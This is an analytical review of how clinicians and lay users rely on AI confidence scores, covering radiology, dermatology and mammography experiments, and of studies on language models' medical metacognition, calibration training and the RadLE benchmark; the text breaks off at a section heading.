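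*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar loss in a small experiment, which seems from its statistics to have had about 27 participants. Participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right 49.8% of the time. Copying the AI would have brought them to 76% if it had matched its record. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. Participants who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to accept a conflicting one from the AI, with each extra point on the confidence scale lowering the odds by about 42%.

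### Telling people how reliable an AI is

People in these experiments cared about accuracy, but they responded to whatever signal of confidence they had. How well they corrected for a misleading signal depended on whether they could check it. Readers of the language models' explanations did not see the correct answers, so they couldn't discover that the wording was uninformative. The participants in Milan learned the correct answer within seconds and still corrected too little. Outside the laboratory, people often find out late or never whether an AI was right.

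Telling users how reliable an AI is might spare them from having to discover it themselves. In their second experiment, Zonca and colleagues gave 43 new participants this information before they worked with each adviser. A screen showed the accuracy and average confidence of both the participant and the adviser. It also charted their confidence ratings for right and wrong answers, to show their metacognitive sensitivity. The screen was similar to the report that Lee and colleagues propose.

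Participants still gave their own judgement too much weight and still didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual trials. Zonca and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is how people combine information, not a lack of it. This is a serious problem for the proposal, but the experiment didn't test it completely. The instructions explained how to read the chart but not how to use it when taking advice, whereas Lee and colleagues suggest training people to recognize whose confidence deserves more trust.

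Information about the case at hand may work better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better. The article applies these findings to physicians, but its abstract doesn't identify the participants as physicians, so the findings may not carry over to physicians.

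An AI's record on similar cases lets the user check an individual confidence score, which a single overall figure does not. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence that a dark patch in the prostate's transition zone is harmless, but it was right about only 12 of the last 20 such patches. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to look again, even if the system's confidence was reliable on most other scans. To provide this record, a hospital would need to decide which cases count as similar and know the true diagnosis in enough past cases of each kind.

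## Clinicians reading images and cases with AI confidence

Clinicians know far more about their cases than online workers know about census records, so they should be better at catching an AI's mistakes, but there is less evidence on whether they are. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, reports that most radiology studies evaluate algorithms without the doctors who use them. An early exception, a chest X-ray study reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), found that AI may mislead radiologists when it contradicts their own reading.

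### A language model's advice on chest images

In August 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a study by Jiyoung Song, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases on X-ray, CT, MRI or PET. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a post by the imaging vendor RT Medical, adds that the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and that readers chose from a list of diagnoses. They first worked without help, then in a second session saw a suggested diagnosis and a rationale from one of two AI set-ups, assigned at random.

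In one set-up, GPT-5 received patient information and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the same patient information and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions with the whole improvement, but the model changed too, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the descriptions contributed.

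The main outcome was "adequate interaction" between reader and model, which seems to mean accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. After adjustment for other factors, the model's confidence (odds ratio 3.82) and the reader's expertise (odds ratio 2.06) both predicted adequate interaction.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a reader who handles half of the suggestions well has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.82 raises the share handled well to 79%, and multiplying them by 2.06 raises it to 67%. For a reader who starts at 80%, or odds of 4, the same ratios raise the share to 94% and 89%.

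These ratios don't establish that the model's confidence matters more than the reader's expertise, because each depends on the scale used, and one step in confidence may be a bigger change than one step in expertise. The estimate for confidence is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.003 implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.2.

The result also doesn't prove that readers paid attention to the model's confidence. If confident suggestions are right 90% of the time and the others 40%, a reader who ignores confidence and accepts 80% of all suggestions will handle 74% of the confident ones correctly and 44% of the others. That gives an odds ratio of 3.6, close to the one in the study. Unless the analysis also adjusted for whether each suggestion was right, the association could come entirely from the model's metacognitive sensitivity. A better test would be whether readers accepted wrong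 suggestions more often when the model was confident.

The association between confidence and good decisions was weaker among expert readers, with a further odds ratio of 0.79. If the analysis divided readers into two levels of expertise, the odds ratio for experts would be about 3.0 (3.82 × 0.79). RT Medical attributes the weaker association to specialists comparing the model's answer with their own hypothesis.

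### Good rationales for wrong diagnoses

Song and colleagues also scored the quality of the model's rationales out of 5. When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71).

AuntMinnie shows an example of each effect. A 50-year-old woman had a lump on the front of her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive rationale, scored 4, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Four of five readers accepted the model's suggestion. In the other case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him on their own, but all five chose the right diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestion and a rationale scored 5.

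Whether better rationales help overall depends on how often the model is right. For example, a reader might reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones. If the odds ratios refer to one point on the quality scale, a rationale that scores one point higher would change these figures to 25% and 53%. Over 100 suggestions from a model with 76% accuracy, the reader would accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones. With 27% accuracy, the increases would be about one correct suggestion and ten wrong ones.

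In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations similarly raised online readers' confidence without helping them recognize errors. But the Seoul result is only a correlation, and the model may have written better rationales for some kinds of case than for others. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment that randomly assigned radiologists to receive no advice, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step rationale.

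Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Their odds of doing so were 0.54 times as high, which would lower an acceptance rate of 40% to 26%. Experts may also benefit less from the help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a brain MRI study by Severin Schramm and colleagues, in which a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced readers the most and that of expert neuroradiologists only marginally. Together, the two studies suggest that the readers who benefit most from a model are also the most likely to accept its mistakes.

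Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis were also less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80). This may not reflect good judgement, because confident readers might reject correct suggestions just as readily.

### Dermatologists who kept their own view

An experiment with dermatologists shows the need to look at both kinds of advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to give wrong ratings on five of the images. They counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, whatever the diagnosis.

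The AI's confidence contained no information about its errors. The researchers placed its rating at a random point 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, whether the advice was right or wrong. Its confidence therefore always looked fairly high, and its expected type 2 AUC was 0.5.

The table divides the 5,352 decisions by whether the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's advice were right.

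| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and gave it up in the other 14%. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to a right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The 86% is therefore not good evidence of judgement, since they were slightly more likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice than to correct a wrong answer after right advice.

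Küper and colleagues report that participants moved their ratings further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. The difference was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and most of these movements didn't change the participant's answer.

The advice raised the dermatologists' average accuracy by only one percentage point, to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have made them 79% accurate. They couldn't improve on the AI partly because it happened to fail on images that they also found hard. Before seeing any advice, they were right in 67% of the cases where the AI was right and 51% of those where it was wrong, even though the researchers had chosen its errors without regard to difficulty.

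Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less, but their accuracy gain didn't differ significantly from that of their junior colleagues. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points among those with more than five years of experience and by 0.7 points among the rest.

The chest and skin studies differ in too many ways to show why doctors accept advice in one setting and ignore it in another. One possible reason is that the dermatologists saw only a position on a scale, while the readers in Seoul also saw a rationale. The dermatologists also had no way to tell which advice deserved more trust.

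### Asking physicians to judge the AI's reliability

A hospital could ask its doctors to consider whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 current and former physicians of a Japanese university hospital department. Each physician read 20 medical histories that an automated interview system had taken from real patients. Each history came with the system's list of ten possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one in half of the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

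The physicians who answered this extra question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

They were poor at judging whether the list contained the correct diagnosis. They said it did in 87 of 100 cases when it was there, and in 64 of 100 when it wasn't. Treating their answers as two-level confidence ratings gives an AUC of 0.615. The online readers who judged language models' answers from the explanations did about as well.

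At the end, the physicians who had judged each list estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%. The AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in only 45% of the 381 hospital cases from which the researchers had selected the 20. Sakamoto and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of about 30%. The physicians who hadn't judged the lists estimated 45%, but the groups were so small that the difference between them could be due to chance.

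Physicians who judged the list correctly in a given case were more likely to diagnose that case correctly (54.5% versus 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues treat accurate trust as contributing to accurate diagnosis, but the effect could also run the other way, because a physician who has already worked out the diagnosis only has to look for it on the list.

The extra question prompted physicians to think about reliability but gave them no information for judging it. Sakamoto and colleagues contrast the question with a drone simulation in which a system warned people when they trusted it too much. An informative confidence score for each list might serve a similar purpose, but their experiment didn't include one.

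### Cancers that an AI doesn't mark

Many imaging systems mark only the suspicious areas of an image. Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* reports that doctors may rely too much on an AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. They may also rely too much on the absence of a mark.

Yan Chen, Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, in mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system gave regions a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or higher. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked.

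On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy cases the AI wrongly marked, their median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong marks didn't lead to more false alarms.

The scores may explain this second result. On one healthy mammogram, the system marked three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it. A low score next to a mark may have reassured readers that the region was probably harmless.

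An unmarked region may reassure a reader even more, because the AI seems to have found nothing there. But the cut-off hides how sure the system was, so a radiologist can't tell a region that scored 9, just below the cut-off, from one that scored 0. Lowering the cut-off would reveal some regions that scored just below it, but it would also add marks, and readers already took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

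Eye-tracking suggests that readers searched less carefully when the AI missed a cancer. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But the measured change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. Readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

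The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, so the results can't show how many cancers doctors would miss in ordinary screening. All the readers also did the unaided round first, and they had little experience with the AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well might not notice when a software update changes its performance. She advises each hospital to test its system regularly on cases that represent its own patients.

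The experiment compared reading with AI to reading without it, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. To separate them, researchers would have to show readers the same marks on the same images, with the scores visible in one round and hidden in another.

### When the doctor is confident and wrong

A doctor who receives an AI's confidence score has to weigh it against their own confidence, which may be no more reliable. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites evidence of overconfidence in dermatology, pathology, radiology and internal medicine. It also cites a finding that dermatologists change their minds about a lesion less often when they are more confident.

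A 2026 study in *Radiology* by Eyal Bercovich, Rakefet Ackerman and colleagues at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital compared clinicians' confidence with their accuracy on bone X-rays. Gueta (2026), in the Hebrew news report *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, says that 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether each bone had a tumour or was normal. They practised on three X-rays and then judged 48 of varying difficulty, and the researchers analysed 2,806 decisions. On the hardest X-rays, participants were right about 37% of the time, but their confidence averaged about 80%.

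With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time. The hardest images must therefore have misled most participants, perhaps because a tumour looked like normal bone or a normal feature looked like a tumour. If the researchers classed images as hard because many participants got them wrong, this would exaggerate the gap between confidence and accuracy, but participants would still have been very sure of many wrong answers.

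These figures show poor calibration on hard images, but not whether the clinicians had poor metacognitive sensitivity overall. If their confidence was 95% on easy images and 80% on hard ones, for example, it could still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Other studies of clinicians give mixed results. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a test of detecting melanoma on the face, participants tended to be right more often when they were confident. In one part of the test, all four groups were right in 76% to 80% of their high-confidence diagnoses. But in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence varied only from 6.1 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale across seven cases, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. The case that most participants got wrong had an average confidence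 of 6.3.

Overconfidence can make a doctor reject good advice even when the AI's score is accurate. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a bone is normal, and a well-calibrated AI is 70% sure that it has a tumour. If tumours and normal bones are equally common in these cases and the two make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from each judgement:

$$\text{odds of a tumour} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.58$$

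These odds correspond to a 37% chance of a tumour, so the doctor would keep the verdict "normal". But if the doctor is right only 37% of the time on images like this one, whichever verdict they give, the calculation changes:

$$\text{odds of a tumour} = \frac{0.63}{0.37} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 4.0$$

The chance of a tumour is now about 80%, and the AI's verdict is the better one. Taking the more confident answer would be a mistake here, because the doctor's 80% confidence is higher than the AI's 70% but much less accurate.

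A hospital could correct for this by recording doctors' confidence and comparing it with later diagnoses, just as it would to recalibrate an AI. It would also need a way to identify the hard X-rays, because a doctor who is 80% sure is probably right much more often on the others.

Gueta points out that doctors also use their confidence to decide whether to finish a diagnosis, order another test or consult a colleague. A doctor who is 80% sure of a wrong answer may not order the test or consult anyone. If an X-ray misleads most readers, a colleague would probably make the same mistake, so another kind of test may be more useful than a second opinion.

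## Language models answering medical questions

Language models now pass medical licensing exams, but two papers disagree on whether the models' confidence is useful to doctors. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models with expert-level exam results had trouble recognizing the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question had no answer. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, reports that a small model's confidence separated its right diagnoses from its wrong ones with a type 2 AUC of 0.876. These results can both be true because the papers tested different abilities on tasks of very different difficulty.

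### Questions with no right answer

Griot and colleagues' test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 questions, mostly in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". In 1,096 questions, one of the ordinary options is right. In another 115, all four are wrong, so the right choice is "None of the above". The remaining 162 can't be answered, so the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". Some of these are malformed, and 100 ask about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. The models also rate their confidence in each answer.

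GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, chose "I don't know" for only 6 of the 162 unanswerable questions (3.7%). *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) quotes this figure and adds that the share rose to 44–52% when the prompt warned that some questions might have no answer. The warning contained no medical knowledge, so the low first figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the task, perhaps as an ordinary exam, where "I don't know" is never the right answer.

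The scoring is also strict, because MetaMedQA counts "None of the above" as wrong on questions about the Glianorex, an imaginary organ, even though it is a sensible reply. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested Jev, a model that only assigns probabilities to options on a list. On the 100 Glianorex questions, it picked an ordinary option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

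*Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that the test misses an ability the models have. It reports that ChatGPT, when asked "could you be wrong" after answering a Glianorex question, recognized that the organ was fictional. This is a single exchange, and a doctor who accepts the first answer would never see the second. The follow-up question would help only if it led the model to express more doubt about wrong answers than about right ones.

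*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes MetaMedQA but scores it only on whether the model chose the correct option. A model could therefore score higher on that version without its confidence becoming more informative.

### Alzheimer's disease or depression

Nazzal wrote a program that generated 45 short case descriptions. For each, the model had to say whether the patient more likely had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems related to depression, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The evidence favoured one diagnosis strongly, moderately or not at all, and the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case appeared with three versions of the prompt, making 135 trials. The evidence favoured neither diagnosis in 27 trials, so only the other 108 had a correct answer.

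The main model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. It was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials, with an average confidence of 78%. Its confidence was about 5 points lower when information was missing, but no lower when the information conflicted.

A model could get a high type 2 AUC on this test just by reporting higher confidence on cases with stronger evidence. Nazzal therefore adjusted for the strength of the evidence, the quality of the information and the version of the prompt, and confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

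The result depends on only seven errors. All seven were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's, five with conflicting information and two with missing information. Since each case appeared three times, the errors came from at most five cases. Nazzal warns that errors were sparse and the confidence values coarse. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.97, but the real uncertainty is larger because the formula treats repeated versions of a case as independent. The paper's M-ratio of 0.31, which Nazzal calls exploratory, depends on the same few errors.

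The confident errors also occurred in one kind of case, where moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression. The model was right in only 4 of 9 of these trials, but its confidence averaged 73%. A doctor might well want help with this kind of patient.

Nazzal ran the same test on four other OpenAI models. The type 2 AUC was 0.919 for gpt-5, 0.786 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.644 for gpt-5-nano. The newest, gpt-5.5, made no errors, so its AUC was undefined. Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models don't necessarily have more informative confidence. But gpt-5 made only six errors and gpt-4.1-mini four, too few to rank the two models. The low figure for gpt-5-nano is more reliable, because that model made 31 errors.

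### Why the two papers disagree

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports MetaMedQA results for two of the models that Nazzal tested. The table combines these results with those of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, who tested Jev and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol at its medium reasoning setting. The third and fourth columns show how often each model chose the option when it was correct.

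| Model | Accuracy | "None of the above" | "I don't know" | Expected calibration error | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% | 0.276 | 0.58 |
| gpt-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.062 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| Jev | 74.8% | 53.9% | 10.5% | 0.063 | 0.85 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The type 2 AUC of gpt-4.1-nano was 0.876 on Nazzal's cases but only 0.582 on MetaMedQA. In Nazzal's cases, the text often showed how hard the diagnosis was, for example by leaving out a memory test. An exam question may look equally straightforward whether or not the model has learned the fact it needs.

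The age of the models matters too. On the same MetaMedQA questions, gpt-5.5 had an AUC of 0.819. Griot and colleagues' title is therefore too broad for newer models, at least as a claim about whether their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Recognizing that a question has no answer is a different ability. GPT-6 Sol had an AUC of 0.80 but chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 unanswerable questions. The other 148 account for most of its 237 errors. Only 57 of the 237 errors had a confidence below 90%, so at least 91 of the errors on unanswerable questions had a confidence of 90% or more.

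Although gpt-4.1-nano is much weaker than GPT-6 Sol, it chose "I don't know" three times as often, probably because the prompts differed. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* also asked the models on every question whether they needed more information, which may have had the same effect as Griot and colleagues' warning. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no such hint.

Models also give too few noncommittal answers when the evidence itself is uncertain. In PubMedQA, a test in which models answer research questions from medical paper abstracts, "maybe" was the right answer for 55 abstracts. Jev chose it for 15 of them, and GPT-6 Sol did about as badly.

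A hospital could still catch unanswerable questions if a model's confidence were lower on them, whichever option it chose. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not test whether this was true of Jev. They suggest asking the model separately whether the record contains enough information for a diagnosis, but they did not try it.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Steyvers and Peters think studies of language models' metacognition disagree partly because they measure confidence in different ways. They count Griot and colleagues' work among the studies that ask the model to state its confidence, while several of the more favourable studies use token probabilities. Nazzal also used stated confidence, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement with Griot and colleagues. It does affect how well a model does on medical questions, however.

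Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol and Jev on MetaMedQA, PubMedQA and DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals. GPT-6 Sol had to state a probability for every option, while Jev computes its probabilities directly.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.85 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.80 |
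| PubMedQA | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.77 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.73 |
| DiagnosisArena | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.77 |

On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers. When it stated between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time. A doctor who took a stated confidence of 85% literally would be badly misled, though a hospital could use past cases to correct the number.

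Much of the information in GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores is in small differences near the top of the scale. If a doctor treated every score of 90% or more as "sure" and every lower score as "unsure", the type 2 AUC would fall from 0.80 to about 0.60. Rounding the scores or replacing them with a few verbal labels could therefore discard most of their information.

Jev had the higher AUC on MetaMedQA, meaning its confidence better separated its correct answers from its errors, but it also made more errors than the other model. Its higher AUC therefore didn't make it more useful for deferral. When each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest confidence, both were right about 94% of the time.

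On DiagnosisArena, Jev's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. About one in four of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Many diagnostic tasks look more like DiagnosisArena than like an exam, so a hospital can't assume that a good result on exam questions will carry over to them.

These results don't isolate the effect of where the confidence comes from, because Jev and GPT-6 Sol are different models with different training. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also ran each model only once and call their findings preliminary. They requested GPT-6 Sol's token probabilities as a third measure but received incomplete data. A hospital that uses a commercial model may have the same problem and have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on asking it the same question repeatedly.

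Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured confidence by asking 34 models the same radiology questions repeatedly. Scores of this kind usually have the form

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread. If all the answers are the same, the score is 1. If they are spread evenly over the options, it is 0. With four options and 20 samples, a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.77 and a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.86. The score measures stability, so it isn't a probability of being right.

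When the models saw only the question and its options, the average score was 95% for right answers and 87% for wrong ones. Wind and colleagues suggest that confidence could work as a filter only if it were at least 30 points higher on right answers than on clinically dangerous wrong ones. This standard is hard to justify, because a small gap can be enough if the scores vary little within each group. In Nazzal's test, the averages for right and wrong answers differed by only about ten points, yet the type 2 AUC was 0.876. Wind and colleagues' averages are a reason not to use a fixed cut-off such as 80%, but they don't establish that agreement has low metacognitive sensitivity.

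### Training models to give better confidence

A developer can also train a model to give more useful confidence scores. Reinforcement learning gives each output a reward and makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward can be based on a proper scoring rule, for example 1 minus the Brier score for that answer.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. If it reports 100% confidence every time, its average reward is 0.70. If it reports 70% every time, its average reward rises to 0.79. If it is right on 95% of one half of the questions and 45% of the other half, and reports the matching figure for each question, its average reward is 0.85. The scoring rule therefore rewards metacognitive sensitivity as well as calibration, but the model can earn the extra reward only if it can tell the two halves apart.

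TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, says it used reinforcement learning to make Jev's probabilities match observed frequencies. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested only the finished model, so they can't tell how much the training contributed. Jev was still overconfident on average in every test, and its calibration error was more than twice as large on PubMedQA as on MetaMedQA. They cite an earlier evaluation of Jev on radiology reports that recommended recalibrating its probabilities for each task.

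There is clearer evidence that training can raise the type 2 AUC. Steyvers and Peters describe a method that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. This made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers and others trained a model on general-knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. On MetaMedQA, its two AUC measures rose from 0.67 to 0.75 and from 0.66 to 0.80, although the training had included no MetaMedQA questions.

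The gains didn't carry over everywhere. On legal questions, the first measure rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, and the second fell from 0.70 to 0.66. Training on mathematics alone barely helped with general knowledge. Training on a different confidence task with the same three sets of questions left the first measure on MetaMedQA unchanged at 0.67.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The training minimized the squared error of this prediction. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of that improvement may come from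 how confidence was measured, because the researchers asked the models for a number before training but read their confidence from inside the network afterwards.

For one model trained on medical questions, the new confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics, but 0.94 with how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option. The researchers measured this concentration with the same entropy formula, using the model's exact probabilities instead of repeated answers. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99.

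The difference matters when a model gives a wrong answer high probability. Suppose it gives 95% probability to the wrong drug and divides the rest equally among three others. Its agreement score is 0.82, the same as if the 95% were on the right drug. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence was much too high on many questions of this kind. They suggest that a model may have no internal sign that such an answer is wrong.

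The study tested small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. But its result suggests that training on general questions will mostly help a model flag medical answers that change from one attempt to the next. To catch the errors a model makes consistently, developers would probably need training questions close to the cases it will see in use.

### Larger models, more context and confident errors

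In a December news item, *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, Yesil (2026) writes that using larger clinical language models, more context and more computing raises average accuracy but also increases the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The claim appears to come from Wind and colleagues' study, whose results support a narrower conclusion.

Wind and colleagues tested 34 models, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 written radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had labelled which options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The researchers call an error dangerously overconfident if the model chose one of these options with an agreement score of at least 0.80. The last column of the table below shows the rate of these errors divided by the rate of all errors.

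| What the model received | Accuracy | Answers contradicting the evidence | Dangerously overconfident errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 73.5% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 30% |
| Evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 27% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 31% |
| Text from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 24% |
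| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 37% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 11.6% | 6.0% | 23% |

On average, models made at least as many dangerously overconfident errors when given the question alone as in any other condition, and they contradicted the evidence most often. So Yesil's claim of an increased risk is wrong as a general statement about these averages.

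Compared with a single search, the multi-step search raised accuracy by 2 points but also raised dangerously overconfident errors from 5.7% to 8.0%. These errors were more common than with no search at all in 18 of the 34 models and less common in 14. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the multi-step search and might not notice that more than a third of the remaining errors were both risky and confident.

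The evidence written by a clinician had by far the largest effect, but no hospital could provide it, because the clinician knew the right answer when writing it. Its effect shows how well the models could do with ideal information. Even with this evidence, the models' agreement score on high-risk errors averaged 85%, so the evidence made these errors rarer without making the remaining ones look doubtful.

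The study is less informative about model size, since the models also differed in design and training. Across all models and conditions, confidence on wrong answers was 0.4 points higher for each extra point of accuracy. This fits the concern that a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to spot, but it doesn't show that size is the cause.

Asking eight of the models each question repeatedly and taking the most common of up to 20 answers changed the average rates of high-risk errors by less than a percentage point. Wind and colleagues also let groups of three models vote. On about 6% of questions, all three chose the same wrong option, so a doctor who treated their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

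The most harmful errors came from a small set of questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option when given only the question, and on one, 33 models did. A hospital that identified such questions in its own tests could send similar cases straight to a radiologist, whatever confidence the model reported.

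## A radiology benchmark that penalises confident errors

Most tests of medical AI count only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) deducts points for confident wrong diagnoses. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 AI models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. For each case, they could name a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know".

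The benchmark's first version measured only accuracy. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) found that radiologists were right on 83% of its 50 cases, trainees on 45% and the best model, GPT-5, on 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model was right on 51% of the same cases.

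Suvrankar Datta, who heads the lab, told ReachMD that the team added the confidence scale and the "I don't know" option because models gave an answer even when they didn't know it. He said an unsure doctor would ask a colleague or look the case up.

### Points for a single case

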